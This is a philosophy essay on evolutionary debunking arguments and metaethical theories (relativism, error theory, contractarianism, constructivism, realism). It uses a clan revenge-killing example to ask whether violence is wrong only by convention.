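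This flexibility is also a weakness, because if culture can include or exclude anyone from the group, an inherited aversion to harming its members fits almost any rules about harm. Dale says that taboos with nothing in common across cultures would count against the model in general. To test the model for violence, researchers would need to find out whom a community counts as its own without looking at whom it permits people to kill. For example, they could ask whom its members feed or mourn.

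Like Prinz and Garvey, the Levys suggest that people everywhere may have discovered rules against harming others on their own. Dale objects that, in the short term, harming others often benefits the person who does it, so people would not keep to such a rule if they had to discover it themselves. But communities punish people who break their rules, so restraint can be in a person's interest even without an inherited aversion to harming others.

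| Belief | What selection may have contributed | What it leaves to learning or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a member of my group is wrong | Aversion to harming companions; fear of retaliation and of losing allies | Who belongs to the group and which killings are justified |
| Avenging my brother is right | Attachment to relatives; anger at attackers | Why revenge is a duty and who may be killed |
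| Killing an outsider is equally wrong | Sympathy that can extend to strangers | Why group membership makes no difference |

Selection is probably best at explaining the ban on killing within the group, because both kinship and cooperation would favour it. It explains the desire for revenge about as well, but many societies do not regard revenge as a duty, so culture must have more influence on whether people see it as one. Selection is worst at explaining why anyone would think an outsider's life matters as much as a group member's.

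### Beliefs that people reach by reasoning

The philosopher William FitzPatrick argues that natural selection may have given us the ability to reason without determining the conclusions we reach. People have discovered truths about quantum physics, for example, even though our ancestors did not need them. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can likewise give reasons, such as the suffering it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that selection can hardly explain why some people believe we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers, or stop having children altogether.

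The belief that killing an outsider is as wrong as killing a member of one's own group looks like another product of reasoning. Vlerick, in *Better than Our Nature?*, argues that empathy and a sense of fairness evolved within the group, but that people who reason about them can find no principled difference between members and outsiders. He doubts that concern for outsiders is just an old instinct misfiring in modern conditions, as our craving for sugar does. People often have to make an effort to overcome their bias against outsiders, which suggests that reasoning is working against instinct.

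Street replies that moral reasoning always tests some moral beliefs against others, so if selection has distorted the beliefs we start with, we are using distorted beliefs to correct distorted beliefs. FitzPatrick answers that this assumes selection has distorted nearly all our moral beliefs, which is what Street was supposed to show. The biases Dale describes make FitzPatrick's answer more plausible, because they are only one of several influences on moral beliefs.

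Street also argues that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be as specialised as the eye, and that nothing so complex is likely to arise as a by-product. FitzPatrick thinks general intelligence and the ability to use norms would be enough. This is plausible for extending the belief that killing is wrong from neighbours to outsiders. A man who thinks killing his neighbour is wrong because the neighbour wants to live can see that outsiders want to live too. But he could also make his beliefs consistent by caring less about his neighbour. Consistency does not tell him which belief to change, so he still needs some reason to trust his original belief about his neighbour.

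### A third fact behind belief and truth

David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg try to explain why the starting points might be right even if moral facts did not cause them. Two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if the same person set both. Similarly, a third fact might explain both why people hold a moral belief and why it is true. Enoch's version begins with the claim that survival is good. Selection gave people beliefs that helped them survive, so many of those beliefs led them towards something good.

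A similar argument could begin with suffering. Injuries hurt, and badly injured people tended to leave fewer children, so selection made people dislike suffering and resent those who cause it. If suffering really is bad, people are often right to condemn violence. The argument would support the ban on killing within the group, but it would support revenge only where revenge prevents more suffering than it causes. Because outsiders can suffer just as much, it would also support equal concern for them, even if selection never favoured the belief that they deserve it. It would not explain why a painless killing is wrong, but Enoch's claim about survival might.

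Debunkers will object that selection also gave us the beliefs that survival is good and suffering is bad, so we cannot rely on them. Realists can reply that nobody can defend eyesight without relying on observation either, since we used our eyes to gather the evidence that accurate vision helped our ancestors. Street would say that we can explain why accuracy was useful in the case of vision, whereas realists have no such explanation for moral beliefs. Critics also object that, on the third-factor view, the match between what selection favoured and what is good remains a lucky accident.

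Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on attitudes. Some patients on certain drugs say they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is not clearly bad for them. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person wants it to stop, the badness of pain depends partly on that person's attitude.

A realist could accept that suffering involves minding the pain, and still say that suffering is bad whatever anyone believes about it. On this view, a beating victim's pain is bad because the victim minds it, even if the attacker thinks it doesn't matter. Street would not call this full realism, but it may be enough to say that the attacker is mistaken. The realist would still have to show that one person's pain gives other people a reason not to cause it. Street's argument covers only the reason that pain gives the person who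 feels it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Street says her dilemma arises from any good explanation of our moral beliefs that leaves out moral truth, not only an evolutionary one. If boys in the clan learn the duty of revenge by copying honoured men, and would have copied them whatever they did, that process does not track moral truth either. Realists therefore cannot escape the dilemma by showing that morality is learned rather than evolved.

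Some critics think that Street's argument would then undermine far more than morality. The lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the objection that it would apply equally to reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would also depend on our attitudes, which many people find absurd. Street accepts that her argument probably extends this far. But anyone who thinks evolution has made human reasoning generally unreliable must also distrust the reasoning behind evolutionary biology, including the causal premise.

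Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that debunking arguments presuppose that moral truth is objective. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, as Street thinks, evolution can influence those attitudes without leading us away from it. Kahane also argues that philosophers cannot combine the sweeping argument of Joyce and Street with a selective one that debunks only some moral beliefs. If evolution undermines every moral belief, it gives us no reason to prefer concern for outsiders to revenge.

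### Debunking some moral beliefs but not others

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer hope to use evolution to undermine some moral beliefs while keeping the rest. Greene began with the finding that most people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but would permit flipping a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five. In brain scans, thinking about the push produced more activity in areas involved in emotion, while thinking about the switch produced more in areas involved in reasoning. Greene suggests that evolution gave us an emotional aversion to hands-on violence and that we later invent principles to justify it. He concludes that we should trust this aversion less and judge acts by their consequences.

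The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests changing the footbridge case so that a switch operates a lever that knocks the man off. If people still object, their objection cannot be only alarm at touching him. A strong emotional reaction does not show that a judgement is wrong, since people could reasonably be horrified by a real injustice. Greene's argument is also a problem for opponents of violence, because it casts doubt on one of the feelings that most directly keep people from acting violently.

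Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) argue that everyone's good counts equally. They think evolution explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and their allies, and that this explanation undermines those preferences. Complete impartiality would not have helped anyone have more children, so they attribute it to reason. Of the three beliefs in the revenge case, this argument seems to favour the belief that killing an outsider is equally wrong.

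However, selection explains the ban on killing a group member at least as well as it explains revenge. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit revenge, it also discredits that ban. The claim that killing an outsider is *equally* wrong then helps little, because someone who condemned neither killing would also treat them equally. To condemn both, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need a reason to think that death or suffering is bad, and a debunker can ask where that belief came from.

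FitzPatrick shows that a debunker could also give an evolutionary explanation of impartiality. When people lived in small groups and rarely met strangers, a tendency to sympathise with anyone nearby could have been useful, and there would have been little selection pressure to limit it. Concern for distant strangers might be this tendency misfiring, with some reasoning added later. If the mere possibility of such an explanation discredits loyalty, it discredits impartiality just as much. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that people have since discovered good reasons for impartiality, but defenders of special duties to family could say the same. To advance the argument, either side would need evidence of how people actually came to hold these beliefs.

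Even good evidence of that kind would not be enough without a moral premise. Suppose we knew that people care less about killing outsiders because this attitude helped their ancestors. This would show that they are mistaken only if group membership makes no difference to how wrong a killing is. That is a moral claim, and anyone who accepts it can reject the bias without knowing anything about evolution. Street relies on a similar judgement when she uses bias against outsiders as an example of a belief explained by natural selection rather than by its truth. She says that more and more people think the bias is unjustified.

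An evolutionary explanation can still weaken an argument that relies on a feeling of certainty. If the brother says that revenge must be right because he feels so certain of it, evolution offers another explanation for his certainty. He would then need a better reason to kill, and it is hard to see what that could be if his target had nothing to do with his brother's death.

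## If morality is a human construct, is violence wrong only by convention?

A popular argument is that people made morality, so it holds only where they accept it. On this view, revenge killing isn't really wrong in a clan that approves of it.

The argument starts from a claim about where morality came from (the origin sense of "construct"), but its conclusion follows only if moral claims depend on human attitudes or agreements (the status sense). The first claim doesn't establish the second. People also learn theorems about prime numbers from each other, but their attitudes and agreements don't make those theorems true. The argument is therefore incomplete without a further premise, that morality is more like money than like mathematics. Several philosophers defend a view of this kind, but they disagree about whose attitudes or agreements matter, and most of them do not conclude that violence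 is fine wherever people approve of it.

### Money, law and morality

Even if morality were like money, nobody could opt out of it alone. A banknote has value only because people accept it, but it keeps that value when one person decides it is just paper. *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Jesse Prinz's book of that name, explains that Prinz sees moral rules in this way, as products of people's feelings that exist independently of what any one person feels at a particular moment.

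Law also binds people who never agreed to it. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of driving on the left in England and on the right in France. Convention determines the side, but drivers in both countries may be subject to the same principle, which is to keep to the side that law and custom require. A driver who ignores the convention may kill someone, and that death is real even though the rule is conventional.

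The comparison with money and law fails in other ways. If everyone stopped accepting a currency, it would stop being money and nobody would have made a mistake, but most people think everyone could be mistaken about killing children. A parliament can repeal a law, but few people think it could make murder right by a vote. Harman adds that a legal demand applies to anyone who meets certain conditions, even if they have no good reason to obey it, whereas a moral demand gives the people it applies to a compelling reason to act. Anyone who thinks morality depends on attitudes has to explain these differences or argue that people are wrong about them.

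### Relativism

In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), a Spanish edition of a 1975 article, Harman argues that morality arises from an implicit agreement in which each member of a group intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same. An act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, just as a dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not with dogs in general.

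On this theory, violence is wrong among people who have agreed to refrain from it. The theory is also meant to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, would gain from a rule against harming each other. But the rich and strong would give most of the help and receive little, so they would accept only a weak duty to help. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, repeats Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor man might not gain from a ban on harm, since he has little to fear from a weak but rich man and could take his wealth. For the same reason, a powerful clan might see no benefit in a truce with a weak one.

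Harman applies relativism only to what he calls inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought not to have done something. In his view, these imply that the person had a reason to act differently. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting only members of the "family" and now has orders to kill a bank manager, Ortcutt. Moral objections would make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, though we can call the employee a criminal, say that such killings are terrible and send the police after him. Similarly, he thinks it sounds too weak to say that "it was wrong of Hitler" to order the extermination of the Jews, and that we would rather call Hitler evil.

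Lomasky replies that a remark can be pointless without being meaningless. If someone told the gangster that he ought to kill Ortcutt, the gangster would understand and agree, so it should also make sense to tell him that he ought not to. This is a good objection to Harman's point about language. But Harman's more important claim is that the gangster may have no reason to hold back, and that could be true whether or not it sounds odd to tell him he ought not to kill.

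Prinz's *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* bases relativism on feelings instead of agreements. On this view, conflicting moral beliefs can both be true, because each is true for the people whose values it expresses. Prinz denies that this means anything goes, since parents who trained their children to be ruthless killers might become their children's victims, and self-destructive values cannot last. He says Hitler relied partly on false beliefs, such as "scientific" racism, and calls Hitler's values pernicious rather than false.

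The argument about self-destruction is much stronger against violence toward neighbours than against violence toward outsiders. Prinz points out that some groups forbid attacks on the hut next door but encourage attacks on the village next door. Values like these can last for centuries.

### Error theory

The philosopher John Mackie began his best-known book with the sentence "There are no objective values." On the usual reading, he thinks that people who call murder wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone feels or wants, and that all such claims are false because nothing has that property. This view is called an error theory of morality. It implies that an avenger's claim to have an objective duty to kill is also false.

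*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this reading and argues that Mackie was not a moral nihilist of any kind. He certainly did not want people to abandon morality. According to the abstract of Mackie (1977), *Ethics*, people must make morality because they cannot discover it, and it is a device whose content changes with human conditions. The New York Review of Books explains that he rejected a view about the status of moral values, not the practice of morality.

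The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two worlds in which people care about the same things, one with objective values and one without, and saw no real difference between them. In a passage quoted in *J. L. Mackie*, Mackie replies that something backs up people's concerns only in the world with objective values. People in the other world could still fear, hate and punish murder, but they could not truthfully tell a killer who did not share their concerns that he had overlooked a fact about value.

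### Violence and the social contract

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people without a common power to protect them have good reason to attack first, because they fear that others will. Nothing they do to each other is unjust, since there is no agreement to break. Violence becomes unjust once people have given up their right to attack and a ruler makes it safe to keep the agreement. Hobbes also thought that people can work out by reason some rules for staying alive. One is that people taking revenge should consider the future good it will do, not the size of the past injury. But he held that people are obliged to act on such rules only when it is safe. The right to self-defence survives any contract because, as Harman explains, following Hobbes, nobody can sincerely intend to let others kill them, knowing that they would resist when the time came.

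David Gauthier tried to do without the ruler. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it can be rational to become the kind of person who keeps agreements, provided that others can often tell who is trustworthy. Suppose that two people get 3 each if they keep a truce and 1 each if they fight. Someone who attacks a person keeping the truce gets 4, and the victim gets 0. Let *r* be the share of trustworthy people, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and keep the truce, and *q* the chance that an opportunist fools one of them. Otherwise people fight. On average, a trustworthy person can expect

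1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

and an opportunist can expect

1 + 3*rq*

If half the population is trustworthy, trustworthy people do better, even with imperfect judgement, as long as they recognise each other (*p*) more than twice as often as opportunists fool them (*q*).

Contract theories explain well why two clans of similar strength should make peace, but Lillehammer (2023) points out in *Moral and Political Philosophy* that they do little to account for vulnerable people who cannot take part in rational agreements. A child is protected if the adults of its clan bargain for it. If those adults are dead or too weak to retaliate, the child's enemies may gain nothing by agreeing to spare it.

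### Kantian and Humean constructivism

Constructivists hold that truths about what people ought to do depend on an idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*. On this view, a whole society can be wrong to approve of revenge if its approval would not survive that process. The main disagreement is over whether the process leads everyone to the same moral conclusions.

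Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, thinks it does. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by considering who they are, such as a brother or a member of a clan. But people need such identities only because they are human beings who cannot act without reasons, so anyone who values being a brother must also value their own humanity. Korsgaard argues that people share reasons, as they share the meanings of words, so a man cannot treat his own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's. If this is right, an avenger who kills a child acts against the value of humanity, which is the source of his duty to his brother.

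Critics doubt the last step. To talk with an enemy, the avenger has to understand that the enemy has reasons to live, but he may not have to count those reasons as his own.

Sharon Street, whose approach follows David Hume, thinks that nothing in the nature of valuing commits everyone to the same values. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) explains that, in her account, someone has a reason to do something if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other value judgements. The brother might find that killing a child conflicts with his own belief that nobody should suffer for what someone else did. Or he might have wrongly assumed that the whole clan planned the murder. In either case, he could be mistaken about his duty even if everyone he knew agreed with him. But if his judgement survived all such scrutiny, he would have reason to kill.

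### Ethics as a technology

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a social technology. Early humans had enough sympathy to live together but often failed to take account of what others in the group wanted. These failures of altruism led to quarrels, so people worked out rules to prevent or repair the failures. Some rules do this better than others, whether or not people approve of them. On this view, killing is wrong because it is one of the most serious failures that ethics exists to prevent.

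A duty of revenge could repair relations within a clan while making them worse between clans. Kitcher can reply that hostility between clans is the same kind of problem, and that people have gradually extended their rules to deal with it. The clan might answer that its rules were never meant to help outsiders. The original purpose of a rule does not settle how people ought to use it, so Kitcher also needs a reason why people should extend the rules.

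### What mathematics shows

Moral realists can accept nearly everything these philosophers say about the history of morality. People invented the methods of mathematics but used them to discover truths that nobody chose. Likewise, rules against killing may have begun as a way to keep the peace within a group, and people who later reasoned about those rules may have discovered that an outsider's death matters as much as a member's.

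The comparison with mathematics does not show that there are moral truths to discover. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and Prinz says that better instruments and observations lead people to agree in science. He argues that morality has no recognised standard of this kind. He thinks slavery in the West ended because of the industrial revolution, not because anyone had made a moral discovery. Realists can answer that slave owners profited from their error and so had a motive not to see it.

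Relativists can also draw an analogy with mathematics. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more on a sphere, and neither geometry is mistaken. Perhaps moralities with different starting points are equally correct too. To rule this out, realists have to show that a morality ignoring outsiders' suffering starts from a false claim, not just a different one.

### One killing, several answers

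Suppose that a society sincerely approves of killing a rival clan's children in revenge. The theories give different answers about whether this is wrong.

| Position | Is it wrong? | For whom? | On what ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism about agreements (Harman) | It is terrible, but it may not be wrong *of* the killers | People with reason to accept a principle against it | Moral demands bind only those with reason to accept them |
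| Relativism about feelings (Prinz) | Yes and no | Wrong for people whose values condemn it, right for those whose values support it | Moral truth depends on lasting emotional attitudes |
| Error theory (Mackie, on the usual reading) | Not objectively | Nobody | There are no objective values, though people can make and enforce a rule against it |
| Hobbes | Not unjust if the clans have no common ruler; contrary to reason if it does no future good | Anyone who can safely seek peace | Self-preservation |
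| Gauthier | Yes, if both clans would gain from an agreement to stop | Members of both clans | Rational agreement |
| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | Yes | Everyone who acts for reasons | Valuing one's own humanity requires valuing the children's |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | It depends on the killers' other values | The killers, if their values conflict with it | Whether their judgement survives scrutiny |
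| Kitcher | Probably | All the groups whose conflicts ethics has to resolve | It causes the kind of conflict that ethics exists to repair |
| Moral realism | Yes, on most versions | Everyone | What it does to the children, whatever anyone thinks |

None of these theories implies that outsiders must not intervene. Someone who thinks the killers are making no moral mistake can still want to save the children and have good reason to do it.

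### The lone reformer

Now suppose one woman in this society says killing the children is wrong. On the crudest form of relativism, "wrong" just means "my society disapproves of it", so she is mistaken by definition. Every reformer would likewise be mistaken until most people agreed with them.

Harman avoids this result because the agreement he describes concerns what people intend to do, and they can misunderstand what it implies. He imagines a society where everyone, even the slaves, accepts slavery, although the society's other principles and the facts imply that nobody should own slaves. People overlook the conflict because they believe the myth that slaves are less than human. A reformer who exposes the myth is right by the society's own standards, even before anyone else agrees. The woman could similarly argue that her clan spares its own children because they have done nothing to deserve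 death, and that its enemies' children have done nothing to deserve it either.

This reply depends on finding a principle the killers already accept. Harman also considers a society whose principles do not count against slavery at all. Outsiders can call that society unjust, but he thinks they cannot properly say it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He doubts such a society is likely, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently because of their birth. But he accepts that habit and self-interest may outweigh the wish to be consistent. Slaves can then give their owners a new reason to change by threatening to rebel, which small children cannot do.

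On Prinz's theory, the woman's judgement can be true relative to her own values, whatever her neighbours think, but the killers' judgement is then true relative to theirs. The two sides still conflict, because a child cannot be both killed and spared, and they may share other values she can appeal to. However, reformers usually believe that their neighbours have missed something. If the neighbours' values really do support the killing, a relativist can say that the woman opposes them but not that she has seen a moral truth they missed.

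### Does relativism support tolerance?

Relativism gives no reason to accept a universal rule of tolerance, though some people like it because it seems to encourage tolerance. They argue that if no morality is the only true one, nobody should impose theirs on anyone else. But that conclusion is itself a rule for everyone, and it doesn't follow from relativism. A clan that valued conquest could agree that no morality is uniquely true and still attack its neighbours.

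Critics sometimes conclude that relativists contradict themselves. Harman complains that these critics define relativism as the view that there are no universal moral principles but that everyone ought to follow their own group, which is itself a universal principle. Relativists can reject the second claim.

Prinz accepts that relativism does not entail tolerance but thinks it may make people more tolerant, because it removes one incentive for imposing their values on others. That is plausible for a missionary or a colonial governor. But a raider who had believed that outsiders have rights whatever his own clan thinks of them might lose one of his reasons for restraint. Relativists who value tolerance can still defend it as part of their own morality, and they can decide that it does not extend to people who kill children.

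### The consistent aggressor

Constructivists have less trouble with the reformer, because they do not take a society's approval as the test. A harder case for Humean constructivists is a violent person whose values are perfectly consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun, knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Street accepts that this man would have conclusive reason to torture people, and many philosophers think this is enough to refute her theory.

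Street's best reply is to separate what Caligula has reason to do from what morality permits. A commenter on exapologist (2013) reports that Street asks readers to set aside some of their intuitions about language when they judge the case. It may be correct to call the torture immoral, but that does not settle whether Caligula has any overall reason to stop. Everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, and Street's theory does not require them to respect his values.

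She can add that actual aggressors are rarely like this. A real emperor probably loves someone, wants people to admire him and fears being murdered, so some of his own values count against cruelty. The avenger who kills for love of his brother knows what such a loss is like. This makes the problem less urgent in practice, but the theory still leaves it to chance whether any of a violent person's values count against violence.

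Korsgaard can say that Caligula is mistaken, because he values his own humanity while treating other people's as worthless. The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged her with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and seems as bound by it as other people are by morality. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but that if he reflected far enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give up his role. Her reply depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing his victims', which is the most disputed part of her argument. Street doesn't use that step, so she has to accept that reflection might not change Caligula.

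### Can rejecting violence be progress?

A realist can say that people who gave up revenge killing made progress because they came closer to the truth. Constructivists need another measure of progress. Street could say that a clan makes progress when it replaces values that would not survive scrutiny with values that would. Kitcher could say that it makes progress when its new rules do more to prevent and repair conflict.

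Prinz denies that moral values become truer but thinks they can improve in other ways. Sato (2008), in *Reading Prinz's The Emotional Construction of Morals*, explains that Prinz sees no standpoint outside all moralities from which to compare them, so Prinz judges them by non-moral values. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these include consistency, stability and well-being. A clan that accepts compensation instead of killing would probably do better on all three. But a clan that wiped out its rivals might also become more stable. People then have to decide whose well-being counts and how much, which looks like a moral question.

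Any such standard also has a history. People today condemn revenge killing partly because they grew up with ideas about equality that earlier avengers did not share. If they judge the past by those ideas, they will find that things have improved, but the avengers could have used their own ideas to call the same change a decline.

Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, examine a way out of this circle. Kitcher and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson propose judging moral changes by how people arrived at them. Doctors similarly trust a new medicine more if it has passed a double-blind trial, which reduces bias because neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the medicine. Slave owners who discussed slavery among themselves left out the people who knew most about its harms. An inquiry is less prone to bias if everyone affected can take part on equal terms. Communities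 can also try a new practice and see how it affects everyone involved. On this view, two clans would learn more about revenge if they listened to the widows on both sides and tried compensation for some years.

Blunden and Lane object that this method already assumes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing because they are human. A clan that thinks outsiders count for nothing has no reason to give outsiders' widows an equal say. Universalism became widely accepted only recently, and support for it still varies a good deal around the world. Kitcher and Anderson therefore rely on universalism, even though its acceptance is one of the changes they need to show was progress.

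Blunden and Lane try to support universalism by arguing that it helps large numbers of strangers cooperate, and that it works best when people believe in it for its own sake. This makes sense, because people who respect strangers only when it benefits them are not very trustworthy. Universalism also leaves room for special duties to relatives, so a man could put his brother first without being free to kill another man's child. Blunden and Lane say that their account vindicates universalism by showing that it serves a purpose, but does not prove that it is true.

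Their account gives people who live among strangers a reason to keep universalism that does not simply assume it. It offers less to two isolated clans who want nothing from each other, or to victims whose cooperation nobody needs. A constructivist can fairly reply that medical standards have a history too, and nobody distrusts clinical trials just because people invented them. But a trial tests whether patients recover, which does not depend on what anyone values. Two clans that try compensation can count the lives it saves, but if one clan does not care about the other's dead, the count alone will not show its members that they were wrong.
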